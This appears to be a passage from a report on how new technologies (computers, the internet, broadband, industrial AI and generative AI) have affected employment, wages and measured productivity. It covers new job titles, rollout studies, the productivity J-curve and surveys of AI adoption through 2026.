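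The decade-by-decade figures are much less clear. The table shows the share of employment in job titles added since the previous index, alongside another set of estimates by the economist Jeffrey Lin. Esposito and Zhang report both sets.

| Year | *New Frontiers* | Lin |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 9.7% | |
| 1950 | 26.7% | |
| 1980 | | 8.5% |
| 1990 | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| 2000 | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| 2018 | 9.9% (over 18 years) | |

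Data on new job titles are good evidence that new kinds of work appear in large amounts, but they can't date the arrival of that work to within a decade. *New Frontiers* finds little new work in the 1980s and a lot in the 1990s, which would fit computers displacing workers first and creating new jobs about two decades after the first mass-market PCs. Lin, who used a different baseline for each decade, finds almost the opposite. The 1950 figure partly reflects a reorganization of the index. Researchers also don't observe how many people hold each new title, so they have to assume that an occupation's workers are spread evenly across its titles.

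Esposito and Zhang also compare new work with losses elsewhere. Job titles added after 1990 accounted for the equivalent of about 32 million full-time jobs in 2018, nearly three times the 11 million lost since 1990 in occupations that shrank. Together, the occupations that shrank and those that grew more slowly than total employment had about 30 million fewer jobs in 2018 than if they had grown at the average rate. Neither measure of losses isolates the jobs that technology removed or shows whether the people who lost work got any of the new jobs.

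Clerks may often have lacked the skills for the new jobs. *Did the Computer Revolution Shift the Fortunes of U.S. Cities?* (Berger and Frey, 2016) finds that technology favored routine skills in the 1970s, but that after 1980 new job titles appeared mainly in occupations and industries that required abstract skills. It also finds that new jobs shifted toward cities whose workers already had those skills. A clerk in an industrial town might have needed to retrain and move.

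### Why adjustment can take a generation

The economists Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar have modeled how long an economy takes to adjust when a new technology favors some skills over others. Workers already in the labor market can change jobs, and young people can learn different skills before they start work. If their skills are useful in the new jobs, existing workers move quickly and the adjustment is short. Otherwise most of them stay where they are, and the economy adjusts slowly, as young people replace them.

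A hypothetical example shows how slow this can be. Suppose careers last 40 years, so a fortieth of the workforce retires each year. At first 30 percent of workers have the skills that a new technology favors, and employers eventually want 50 percent to have them. Existing workers can't retrain, but half of all new entrants learn the skills from the first year. The share of workers with those skills then rises by half a percentage point a year, reaching 35 percent after ten years, 40 percent after twenty, and 50 percent only after forty.

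High pay for the scarce skills can speed this up. If 70 percent of entrants train for the new work, the share reaches 50 percent in twenty years. But the premium has to stay high long enough to persuade them, and some will later find that too many people made the same choice.

The invented case is extreme, because most people can retrain to some extent. The telephone operators are a milder case, since young women just starting work adjusted much better than the operators did. The model also separates how fast firms adopt a technology from how fast the workforce adjusts to it. If every firm in the example adopted the technology in the first year, the shortage of skilled workers would begin sooner, but training their replacements would still take decades.

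## The internet's effect on wages and jobs, 1995 to 2015

The internet spread faster than electricity or computers, mainly because much of the equipment it needed was already in place. In 1995, an office with personal computers and a telephone line could get online for the cost of a modem and a subscription. Electric motors had required power stations, and the best way of using them had required new factories. The internet is therefore the closest earlier case of a technology that spread over equipment its users already owned, and a good test of whether fast adoption brings fast changes in pay and jobs.

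"Adopting the internet" can mean three things, which happened at different times:

- Basic access, meaning email and web browsing, took off in 1995, the year Netscape released the first finished version of its browser. By 2000 nearly all large American workplaces had it, and many workers used it on the job.
- Advanced business use, in which firms run purchasing, customer service and similar work over the internet, began to spread in 1996. By the end of 2000 about 9 percent of larger workplaces in the average American county had got that far.
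- Broadband, a fast connection that is always on, reached most Norwegian towns between 2001 and 2007 and much of the African coast around 2010.

### American counties in the late 1990s

In *The Internet and Local Wages*, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2012) found that pay in American counties grew faster with internet use only in places that were already doing well. Many people had expected the internet to help poor and remote places most, because cheap communication would let a small town reach distant customers and suppliers.

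Forman and colleagues give fuller figures in a working paper that they released in 2009 and revised in 2010. They used a marketing company's survey of 86,879 private workplaces with more than 100 employees. A workplace counted as an advanced user if it had at least two of seven kinds of internet application, such as purchasing, customer service or technical support. A large company could spend tens of millions of dollars on these systems and needed skilled staff to run them. Forman and colleagues then estimated an equation of this form:

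$$\ln W_{i,2000} - \ln W_{i,1995} = \alpha X_i + \beta N_i + \phi\,(N_i \times Top_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

$W_i$ is average weekly pay in county $i$, $N_i$ is the share of its larger workplaces with advanced internet use, $X_i$ contains the county's other characteristics, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error term. $Top_i$ is 1 for the 163 counties that had more than 150,000 people in 1990 and ranked in the top quarter for income, education and computer-intensive industry. $\beta$ measures how pay growth varied with internet use in the other counties, and $\phi$ measures how much stronger the relationship was in those 163.

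When they leave out $\phi$ and treat all counties alike, $\beta$ is 0.028. A county with average use therefore had pay growth only about 0.25 percentage points higher than a county with none, at a time when pay was rising by about 20 percent over five years. With $\phi$ included, almost all of the relationship comes from the top counties:

| | 163 top counties | Other 2,580 counties |
|---|---|---|
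| Growth in average pay, 1995–2000 | 28.6% | 20.5% |
| Part associated with advanced internet use | 6.5 points | 0.2 points |

Internet use was also associated with about 2.7 points more employment growth in the top counties, but had no measurable link to employment growth elsewhere. The top counties were only 6 percent of all counties, but 42 percent of Americans lived in them, so the gains were less concentrated than the number of counties suggests.

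Forman and colleagues call this a puzzle: "The internet is widespread, but the economic payoffs are not." Businesses in thinly populated areas had been especially quick to get basic access, but that access had no measurable relationship with pay growth. One reason may be that nearly every large workplace had it by 2000, so access varied too little between counties to measure an effect.

They also found that no single advantage was enough. An educated workforce, for example, did little for pay unless the county was also populous, rich and full of firms that already used computers heavily. They argue that the new applications mostly made existing computer systems more useful, and that big cities had the programmers to install them. In CFI.co's *What has the Internet Done for the Economy?* (2012), Greenstein suggests that sophisticated companies in prosperous cities gained most because the internet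 "was enhancing the stuff they were already doing". PCs spread in a similar way, with firms adopting them first in cities with many graduates.

Pay also responded to internet use only where workers were scarce. Among metropolitan counties, the relationship between internet use and pay growth was strong where unemployment had been below the median in 1990, but absent where it had been above. It was also absent in the rust belt, the old industrial region around the Great Lakes. Kalamazoo in Michigan was one of the top 163 counties and had high internet use, but its pay grew more slowly than average, presumably because employers there could hire the workers they needed without paying more.

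The effect seems to have come almost at once in the top counties. Between 1991 and 1995, pay grew no faster in counties that would later use the internet heavily than elsewhere, but a gap opened in 1996. The top counties kept their gains from 1999 to 2005, a period that includes the dot-com crash, but did not pull further ahead.

The gain is suspiciously large, though. On average, 13.5 percent of larger workplaces in the top counties had advanced internet use. If only those workplaces raised pay, they would have had to raise it by almost half to lift the county average by 6.5 percent. The required raise would be somewhat smaller if the adopters were unusually large, but still implausible. Other employers may also have raised pay to keep their staff, but it seems more likely that advanced internet use was partly a marker of places that benefited from the dot-com boom, the surge of investment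 in internet companies that began at about the same time.

Forman and colleagues' result holds when they drop Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, where pay grew by more than 80 percent in five years. They also get similar estimates when they predict each county's internet use from factors that should not affect local pay directly, such as the number of programmers its firms employed in other counties. But some of these factors, such as the county's mix of industries and its links to ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, were probably also related to how strong the boom was there.

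The study had no data on whether the gains went to skilled workers in general or mainly to computer specialists. It also did not adjust for local rents, which may have offset some of the gains. The study is much better evidence that advanced internet use did little for average pay in most counties in its first five years than that it caused large gains in the rest.

### Broadband in Norway

A county's average pay can also stay flat because some workers' gains offset others' losses. To detect this, researchers need to track skilled and unskilled workers separately, ideally in places that got the internet at different times for reasons unrelated to their economies.

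A public program in Norway paid for broadband access points across the country, but its funding was limited, so some municipalities got them years before others. In *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015) used this staggered rollout and several Norwegian datasets on workers and firms.

Suppose one town gets broadband in 2002 and a similar town gets it in 2005. If graduates' pay rises 12 percent in the first town between 2001 and 2004 and 11 percent in the second, the method's estimate of broadband's effect is the difference, one percentage point. The second town works as a comparison only until it gets broadband too.

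The rollout also helps with a problem found in studies of computers, which is that well-run firms tend to buy new technology first. Akerman and colleagues used the spread of access points to isolate the broadband adoption that happened because broadband had become available.

Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015) found that broadband raised skilled workers' productivity and improved their position in the labor market, and did the opposite for unskilled workers. Their evidence suggests that broadband helped educated workers with abstract, non-routine tasks and replaced less educated workers in routine ones, as Autor, Levy and Murnane had argued about computers.

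Because the rollout happened mostly between 2001 and 2007, the study could only detect effects that appeared within a few years of a town's connection. Effects that fast make sense if broadband mainly let firms get more out of computers they already had. But adjustment may not have been complete, since the period was too short to capture workers retraining or young people choosing different courses.

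These are relative estimates, so unskilled workers' pay could still have risen every year.

The Norwegian results suggest that the internet may also have affected skilled and unskilled workers' pay differently in the United States. Forman and colleagues point out that average pay in a county could have stayed the same because skilled workers' pay rose while unskilled workers' pay was flat or falling. They had no separate wage data for the two groups, so their finding of little effect on local pay doesn't mean that nobody's pay changed.

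### Undersea cables in Africa

Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, made a similar comparison in Africa, where undersea cables brought fast internet to the coast around 2010 and land cables carried it inland. Using three data sets covering 12 countries, they compared places close to the land network with places further away, before and after the undersea cables arrived.

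"The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa" (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) reported large increases in employment, including among less educated workers, and little sign that jobs had simply moved from one place to another. Most of the increase was in more skilled occupations. In the countries with data on firms, more firms started up, productivity rose and exports grew. Average incomes also rose. If these results are correct, less educated workers fared much better than in Norway, only a few years after fast internet arrived.

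Roodman (2024), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, a comment with the same main title, re-examined the data and concluded that most of these results are not robust. There are three main problems:

- The results change when Roodman uses other reasonable methods to work out where the surveyed people lived.
- Hjort and Poulsen counted a place as connected only if it was within about 500 meters of a cable. Roodman sees no clear technological basis for this definition, and nearly all of the data sources are too coarse to locate people that precisely. A household could easily end up on the wrong side of the line.
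- Part of the evidence came from satellite measurements of lights at night, a common substitute for missing economic data. A new satellite took over at the end of 2009, just as the cables were arriving, so a change in the instrument could look like economic growth.

An earlier check by Sangnier (2023), *A (partial) Replication Study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)*, reproduced most of the results from the original replication files. But rerunning those files can only reveal calculation errors, while Roodman changed the analytical choices behind them. Roodman's objections are therefore more relevant to whether the cables created jobs, and the African results are now weak evidence of the effect's size or timing.

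### Travel agencies and newspapers

The internet competed unusually directly with American travel agencies and newspaper publishers, which sold information over the phone or on paper. Travelers could book their own flights online, and readers could get news and classified advertisements there for free. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes yearly job counts for both industries. The counts include self-employed people and cover everyone in the industry, whatever their occupation, so they include an accountant at a newspaper but not a travel agent employed by a bank.

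| Year | Jobs at travel agencies (thousands) | Jobs at newspaper publishers (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 162.5 | 490.6 (peak) |
| 1995 | 179.6 | 467.1 |
| 1997 | 191.6 (peak) | 454.1 |
| 2000 | 185.2 | 459.0 |
| 2001 | 169.5 | 435.0 |
| 2002 | 144.5 | 412.9 |
| 2003 | 132.9 | 402.6 |
| 2005 | 125.1 | 395.6 |
| 2007 | 120.9 | 363.7 |
| 2008 | 121.1 | 338.2 |
| 2009 | 99.8 | 294.0 |
| 2010 | 92.6 (below half of peak) | 266.6 |
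| 2012 | 99.7 | 241.4 (below half of peak) |
| 2019 | 107.0 | 145.0 |
| 2025 | 93.8 | 82.2 |

Travel agencies kept adding jobs for two years after the internet opened to commercial use in 1995, and they still employed more people in 2000 than in 1995. Their employment first fell below half its peak in 2010, 15 years after the opening.

Newspaper employment peaked in 1990, before there was a commercial internet, so the internet can't have started the decline. Employment fell by about 5 percent between 1990 and 1995 and by less than 2 percent between 1995 and 2000. The figures available in 2000 were therefore consistent with the internet being harmless to newspapers, or even good for them. Employment did not fall below half of its peak until 2012, 17 years after the internet opened to commercial use.

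Employment at travel agencies and newspapers fell unevenly. Travel agencies lost 52,000 jobs between 2000 and 2003 and another 29,000 between 2008 and 2010, together more than four fifths of the fall from peak to 2010. Newspapers lost about as many jobs in the three years after 2007 as in the seven years before. Routine jobs in general were also lost mostly in and around recessions.

It is hard to say how much of the decline in travel agency and newspaper jobs the internet caused. Travel fell sharply after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Airlines also cut the commissions they paid to agencies in several steps from 1995 and had mostly stopped paying them by 2002, partly because they could now sell tickets on their own websites. For newspapers, the FRED Blog's *Employment in print media*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, attributes the falling employment to people getting their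 news online. Newspaper employment kept falling through the long expansion after 2009, which is the best evidence for a lasting cause. If the recession had been the main problem, some of the jobs should have come back.

Employment at travel agencies grew 16 percent between 2010 and 2017, before the pandemic cut it again. Customers who wanted only a plane ticket had gone, and those who remained probably had more complicated trips to plan.

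The internet also created jobs in publishing. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, payroll jobs at newspapers fell from nearly 458,000 in June 1990 to about 183,000 in March 2016, while jobs in internet publishing and broadcasting rose from about 30,000 to nearly 198,000. The new jobs equaled about 60 percent of those lost.

Reinstatement, the creation of new jobs, unexpectedly came before displacement, the loss of old ones. Internet publishing had grown to 112,000 jobs by April 2000, when newspaper employment had barely started to shrink. It then lost more than 40 percent of those jobs by the end of 2003, just as newspapers were cutting staff. A newspaper worker who lost a job in 2002 was therefore looking for work while online publishing was also shrinking. These job counts don't show how many people moved from one industry to the other, or what happened to their pay.

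### Why the delays differ

The rollout studies found that the internet affected pay within a few years of its arrival, while travel agencies and newspapers took 15 years or more to lose half of their jobs. Part of the gap arises because a comparison of thousands of workers can detect a pay change of a percent or two, which will usually come sooner than the loss of half an industry's jobs. Employment at travel agencies and newspapers first fell sharply in 2001, six years after the commercial opening, a lag much closer to that in the rollout studies.

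The rest of the gap probably arose because some effects had to wait for customers and competitors to change, even when firms adopted the internet quickly. A firm with broadband could reorganize its own offices, but travel agencies lost business only as households got online, became willing to enter a credit card number on a website, and found new companies to buy from. Newspapers also had long-standing subscribers and advertisers who left gradually.

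The part of the internet that spread quickly was mostly basic access. The applications associated with higher pay in the American data were expensive, needed specialists and were still rare five years after the first browsers. Owning the equipment shortened the adoption lag much more for email and the web than for uses that required firms to change how they worked.

The internet's effect on national productivity is harder to date. The productivity revival of 1995 to 2004 began in the same year as commercial web browsing, but growth accounting groups internet equipment and software with computers, so it can't separate their effects. Advanced business use of the internet was probably too rare in the late 1990s to have caused much of the early revival. Email and the web may have helped, but they spread so quickly and widely that comparisons between counties can't measure their effect.

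Broadband spread mostly after 2000, and the firms in the Norwegian study responded to it within a few years. But productivity growth slowed in most rich countries after 2004, so any national gain from broadband was too small to offset whatever caused the slowdown.

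## The productivity J-curve, 2018 to 2025

When firms reorganize around a new technology, statisticians mostly count the cost as a running expense rather than as investment in a lasting asset. According to the theory of the productivity J-curve, this makes measured productivity growth too low while firms build the new assets and too high once they use them. If the theory is right, part of the apparent delay in productivity gains from a new technology could be due to mismeasurement.

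In an older version of the idea, the slowdown is real. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998), by the economists Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg, first circulated in 1994. It models a general purpose technology that is of little use until people have developed enough inputs to go with it. Resources first go into developing those inputs, and output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. Growth picks up only in a second phase, when enough of the inputs exist. In a follow-up, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1996), industries adopt the technology one after another, and each adoption starts its own two-phase cycle.

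The history fits the J-curve only loosely. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compared the electricity and information technology eras and found that productivity slowed more in the second. But firms had too few computers in the 1970s for adoption costs to explain much of that slowdown.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson proposed the productivity J-curve in a 2018 working paper, published in 2021. In their model, firms maintain their output while they prepare for a new technology, but statisticians don't count some of it.

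### How unmeasured investment distorts productivity

Suppose a retailer buys an ordering system for $100,000, and its staff spend $500,000 worth of time learning it and redesigning the warehouse. Statisticians count the system as investment and the staff's hours as labor, but they don't count the redesigned warehouse as output. The retailer seems to be using more labor to produce the same amount, so its measured productivity falls. A few years later, the new layout lets the same staff ship more goods. Statisticians count the extra output but not the asset that helped produce it, so they credit the gain to total factor productivity.

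Write $Y$ for measured output and $N$ for the intangible investment that statisticians miss. $K$ is measured capital, $L$ is labor, $U$ is the stock of unmeasured intangible capital, and $A$ is true total factor productivity. Total output is

$$Y + N = A \, F(K, U, L)$$

Growth accounting works on this total just as it does on ordinary output. Dividing every term by measured output gives

$$g_Y + s_N g_N = (1 + s_N)\, g_A + s_K g_K + s_L g_L + s_U g_U$$

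Each $g$ is a growth rate, and each $s$ is a share of measured output. The share $s_N$ is intangible investment, and $s_K$, $s_L$ and $s_U$ are the incomes of the three inputs. True productivity growth is multiplied by $1 + s_N$ because it raises total output, which is larger than measured output.

The official calculation leaves out $N$ and $U$, so it takes total factor productivity growth to be $g_Y - s_K g_K - s_L g_L$. Rearranging the equation shows what that number contains:

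$$\text{measured TFP growth} = (1 + s_N)\, g_A + s_U g_U - s_N g_N$$

Since $s_N$ is usually small, measured growth is roughly true growth, plus the contribution of unseen capital, minus the growth of unseen investment.

In a hypothetical economy, true total factor productivity grows by 1 percent every year. Intangible capital loses 10 percent of its value each year and earns enough to cover that loss and provide a 10 percent return.

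| | Year 3 | Year 15 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intangible investment, share of measured output | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Growth of intangible investment | 40% | 1% | 2% |
| Income from intangible capital, share of measured output | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| Growth of intangible capital | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| True TFP growth | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Measured TFP growth | 0.52% | 1.40% | 1.14% |

In year 3 the measured rate is 1.02 + 0.30 − 0.80 = 0.52 percent, about half the true rate, because firms are rapidly increasing uncounted intangible investment and have little intangible capital to use yet. By year 15 the investment has leveled off and the capital stock is large, so measured growth is 0.4 percentage points too high. On a graph, the error dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly like a J. It shrinks again as investment and the stock approach the same growth rate.

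Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson expect measured productivity to dip before it rises because firms have to build intangible capital before they can use it. The algebra alone doesn't require this order, and there may be no visible dip if firms increase their intangible investment at a steady pace from the start.

### Estimates for research, hardware and software

Nobody observes what intangible capital earns, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson needed a version of the formula that doesn't require it. They assumed that unseen capital grows as fast as measured capital, and followed the usual practice of giving capital whatever income labor doesn't receive. The formula then becomes

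$$g_A = (1 - \eta) \times \text{measured TFP growth} + \eta\,(g_N - g_K)$$

where $\eta$ is intangible investment as a share of total output. If $\eta$ is 5 percent, measured productivity grows 1 percent, intangible investment grows 10 percent and capital grows 3 percent, true growth is 0.95 + 0.35 = 1.3 percent. The correction is large only if intangible investment is both sizable and growing much faster than capital.

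They applied this to American data from the 1960s to 2017, assuming that intangible investment rises and falls with measured investment in research and development (R&D), computer hardware and software.

| Unseen capital linked to | Adjusted level of TFP compared with the official level |
|---|---|
| R&D | 1.6% lower at the end of 2017 |
| Computer hardware | 3.2% higher at the end of 2016 |
| Software | 12.4% higher at the start of 2017 |
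| All three together | 11.3% higher at the end of 2004, 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 |

R&D needs almost no correction, even though firms spend a lot on it, because that spending has grown steadily for decades and the two errors cancel out. Software investment has usually grown much faster than other investment, so it accounts for most of the gap. The 15.9 percent gap built up over about half a century, or roughly 0.3 percentage points a year.

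The correction enlarges the slowdown after 2004 from 1.23 to 1.49 percentage points a year. Official total factor productivity grew 1.63 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 0.40 percent a year from 2005 to 2017. The adjusted rates are 2.20 and 0.71 percent. The error was already large in the late 1990s, when software alone led official figures to understate growth by up to 1.25 percentage points a year.

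In these estimates, the gap opens mainly in the 1990s. Official figures understated growth most during the revival, when growth was already fast, and the gap for software was still widening in 2017. This timing doesn't fit well with the popular version of the theory, in which firms built up intangible capital in the 1970s and 1980s and saw the gains after 1995. The J-curve therefore explains little of the delay Solow complained about in 1987.

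Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson also made a rougher calculation for AI, and concluded that its effect on measured productivity was small but growing. American output grew 0.55 points a year more slowly from 2010 to 2017 than from 2000 to 2007, and 0.55 percent of 2017 output was $107 billion. Companies were investing $26 billion to $39 billion a year in AI, so each dollar would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of unseen investment alongside it to account for that amount. They considered that plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years. It seems generous even for 2017, because growth depends on how much unseen investment increased that year, not on its total. In a 2022 talk, Syverson similarly calculated that if each dollar spent on AI in Australia came with $5 of unseen investment, Australian output would be about 0.4 percent higher than the official figure.

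### Stock prices as a measure of unseen capital

All these estimates depend on how much unseen capital goes with each dollar of visible capital, which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred from stock market values. Suppose a company owns $100 million of buildings and equipment and $10 million of accumulated R&D, and investors value it at $120 million. If they value the buildings and equipment at cost, they must think the R&D comes with another $10 million of assets that aren't on the balance sheet, such as skilled teams or better procedures.

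"The Productivity J-Curve" compares the market value of American public companies with their ordinary assets and R&D, using about 268,000 yearly observations from 1962 to 2017. A dollar of ordinary assets added almost exactly a dollar to a company's market value, while a dollar of R&D added between $1.50 and $2.80, depending on the controls. The paper therefore estimates that each dollar of R&D comes with roughly a dollar of unseen capital.

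"The Productivity J-Curve" lacks similar company data for hardware and software, which account for most of its final result. It relies instead on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, which estimated that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. The paper uses $10, which implies $9 of unseen capital for every dollar of hardware or software. It also reports results for $5, $3 and $2. The correction for software is smaller at those values but still noticeable.

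There are several reasons to doubt that the extra market value is all productive capital:

- Investors may be wrong. During the dot-com boom they valued many companies far above what they later turned out to be worth, and this method would count some of that optimism as capital. The estimated value of a dollar of R&D also varied a lot from year to year.
- A company with few competitors can be valuable because it charges high prices. The model assumes perfect competition, so it has no place for profits of this kind.
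- Well-run companies probably buy more computers. Investors would value them highly anyway, and the method would credit the difference to capital that came with the computers.
- The main estimates use the same ratio for hardware and software in every year. If a dollar of software needed more reorganization in 1995 than in 2015, the timing of the correction would be wrong.

In the other direction, the method misses any intangible capital unrelated to measured investment. The claim that official statistics miss a lot of software-related investment seems solid, but the 15.9 percent figure is better read as the result of using a ten-to-one ratio than as a measurement.

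The theory is also hard to refute with productivity data alone. Slow growth can mean that firms are making investments the data miss, and fast growth that those investments are producing returns, but a disappointing technology would also produce slow growth. People are already applying the theory to AI. In February 2026, *Fortune* reported on the view that the United States was entering the J-curve's "harvest phase" (Ma 2026). Luck is skeptical in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, because measured capital has been growing more slowly, which is hard to reconcile with an investment boom unless the data omit a great deal of intangible capital.

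### AI in American factories

Data on individual factories avoid some of these problems, because researchers can compare plants that use a technology with plants that don't. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using surveys they helped the US Census Bureau design. They mostly studied types of AI older than chatbots, such as cameras that spot defects or software that predicts when a machine will break. About 23 percent of American plants used some form of this AI in 2021.

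The study's main sample is about 28,500 plants. The study combines the answers about AI into an index and compares plants that were similar in size, industry, equipment, management and use of other digital tools. Plants one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity. Well-run plants probably adopted AI sooner, which would make AI's effect on productivity look better than it is, so even a small negative result is notable.

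They also tried to isolate differences in AI use that were unrelated to plant quality. About 12 percent of managers said that a lack of AI expertise had prevented or delayed its use. Plants that didn't report this problem used slightly more AI, by 0.08 standard deviations, and produced about 6 percent less per worker than otherwise similar plants. If a manager's answer is related to output only through AI use, that small difference in use accounts for the whole 6 percent. Scaling that up to a full standard deviation of AI use gives an estimated loss of 44 percent of total factor productivity.

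The 44 percent figure applies to plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, about 3 percent of the sample, and McElheran and colleagues don't regard it as typical. It may be too large even for those plants, because managers who name a shortage of expertise may have thought harder about AI and run better plants, in which case AI isn't the cause. As a check, McElheran and colleagues looked at small-batch workshops and single-plant firms, two groups in which expertise had no measurable effect on AI use. Expertise had no clear relationship with output there either, which is reassuring, but the margins of error are wide enough that a difference of 6 percent is still possible in both groups.

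The best evidence for the whole J-curve comes from a separate panel of about 55,000 manufacturing firms, which McElheran and colleagues followed from 2012 to 2021. They assume that almost no firms used AI in 2012. The table shows the differences associated with a one-standard-deviation higher AI index in 2017.

| Period | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2017 | Output for given labor and capital | −1.9% |
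| 2017–2021 | Employment | +0.8% |
| 2017–2021 | Sales | +0.5% |
| 2017–2021 | Sales per worker | +0.3% |

MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* describes the decline as temporary. The panel data support a change of direction, but not yet a recovery. The measures for the two periods aren't identical, but a gain of 0.3 percent in four years makes up less than a fifth of a loss of 1.9 percent. The later figures cover only firms that survived until 2021, which probably inflates them, and those years include the pandemic.

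According to estimates for 2012 to 2017, AI raised productivity in firms younger than about 13 years and lowered it in older ones. One reason seems to be that older plants gave up management practices that had worked. Among plants more than 25 years old, those that used more AI were less likely to review performance figures with ordinary workers or tell them the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that abandoning such practices explains roughly half of the productivity loss at these plants. They also find that AI use at one plant raised productivity at other plants of the same firm, so losses at a single plant may overstate the loss to the firm.

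### Mismeasured output and lost output

The term "J-curve" is used for both the national estimates and the factory results, but the explanations differ. For the national estimates, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that firms produce more than the statistics record. For factories, McElheran and colleagues argue that plants really do produce less for a while, which they attribute to costly adjustment and "not just mismeasurement". Hornstein and Krusell's *Can Technology Improvements Cause Productivity Slowdowns?* (1996) had separated two similar effects in a model: workers are less productive with equipment they are still learning to use, and statisticians may underestimate how much better new goods are.

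Unmeasured investment is hard to tell apart from a real loss of output. Suppose a factory takes 10 of its 100 workers off the line for a year to redesign it, and sales fall 10 percent. If the new line works, the factory has made an asset that may be worth as much as the lost sales, and its true productivity hasn't changed. If the new line keeps jamming, the factory has lost the output without gaining a useful asset. The accounts for that year look the same in both cases, including the fall in profit, because firms usually record redesign as an expense.

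Some evidence from American plants suggests real losses. Plants that used more AI had more half-finished goods piling up, as one would expect when production isn't running smoothly. Dropping useful management practices also destroys intangible capital, whereas firms in the national model build it. But losses and investment aren't completely distinct, because Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson count the cost of disruption as part of the new asset. They reason that any competitor who wanted the same working system would have to go through the same disruption.

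Forecasts of the lag depend on whether the early drop in productivity is real. If output is only mismeasured, better statistics would show the gains sooner, and the lag is shorter than it looks. If plants really lose output, the gains do take longer to arrive, and some firms may not survive long enough to benefit.

### Pay and hiring during the dip

Neither version of the J-curve predicts when pay or employment will change. The formula takes hours worked as given and estimates how much productivity the statistics miss, so the same dip in measured productivity could occur while employment rises or falls.

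If the productivity dip is mostly mismeasurement, firms are building new systems during it and may bid up the pay of people who can build them, as some economists think firms did for graduates in the computer era. Demand for these people might then fall just as measured productivity takes off.

Mismeasurement can also distort comparisons of pay with productivity. Suppose workers in the invented economy always receive 60 percent of total output. Between years 3 and 15, unseen investment rises from 2 to 6 percent of measured output, so total output grows about 4 percent more than measured output. Pay per hour therefore also grows about 4 percent more than official output per hour, although workers' share of total output hasn't changed. If firms later cut back on intangible investment, pay will seem to fall behind productivity, which an economist could mistake for a small version of Engels'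 pause.

When output really falls, a firm has less money to pay people, but it may still need more of them, for example to keep the old production line running while it tests the new one. The American plants that McElheran and colleagues studied mostly cut staff. The method that gave the 44 percent productivity loss also gives a fall in employment of about 43 percent for a one standard deviation increase in AI use, with the same doubts about its size. The fall seems to come mainly from older plants. These plants also bought more industrial robots, so some of the cuts may have happened because robots replaced workers, not because sales fell. Wages fell at the older plants too, though it is unclear whether this means pay per worker or the total wage bill, which would fall anyway when people left.

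Employment later grew faster at firms that had adopted AI early, by the 0.8 percent in the table, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5 percent. The 0.8 percent is a relative estimate, so some of the extra jobs may have come from competitors. McElheran and colleagues had no data on individual workers, so they can't tell whether the growing firms rehired any of the people who lost their jobs during the dip.

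## How fast generative AI has spread since 2022

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, became widely available in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. By May 2026, 45 percent of American workers used generative AI for their job. The internet had reached 42 percent of workers by 2003, eight years after it opened to commercial use, and computers took about 16 years to reach a similar share. But most workers who use generative AI use it for a small part of their work, and only about a quarter of American firms report using it. The large gains from electricity came with intensive use rather than with the first motors, so the number of hours and tasks for which workers use AI matters as much as the number of users.

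### Workers and firms

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 each quarter since August 2024. Their results, republished in FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, show that 33 percent of workers used generative AI for their job in both August 2024 and February 2025. The share then rose by about 2.5 percentage points a quarter to 45 percent in May 2026. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55 percent of adults used it outside work and 62 percent used it for any purpose.

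Bick and colleagues recruit respondents from an online panel, which might attract people keener than average on new software. But their results on hours, earnings and industries closely match government surveys. People may also not notice AI built into other programs, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023, but it has changed the question twice. Esposito and Zhang report the figures for the first wording, and Kent Applied, a consultancy that republishes the data, reports those for the two later wordings in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

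| Did the business use, in the last two weeks ... | First result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% (September 2023) | 10% (October 2025) |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% (mid-November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2% (mid-October 2026) | 25.0% (November 1, 2026) |

The jump from 10 to 17 percent came from the new wording. The old question left out simple uses such as drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the second wording change followed an executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence". That change seems to have made little difference to the answers so far. Before it, 41 percent of firms with at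 least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent in each size group below 50 employees.

### Why the surveys disagree

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Jeffrey Allen (2026), compares four estimates from late 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey, 18 percent of firms used AI, while 41 percent of workers did in Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey. In a survey of senior executives, 54 percent of the labor force worked at firms that used language models and 78 percent at firms that used any AI.

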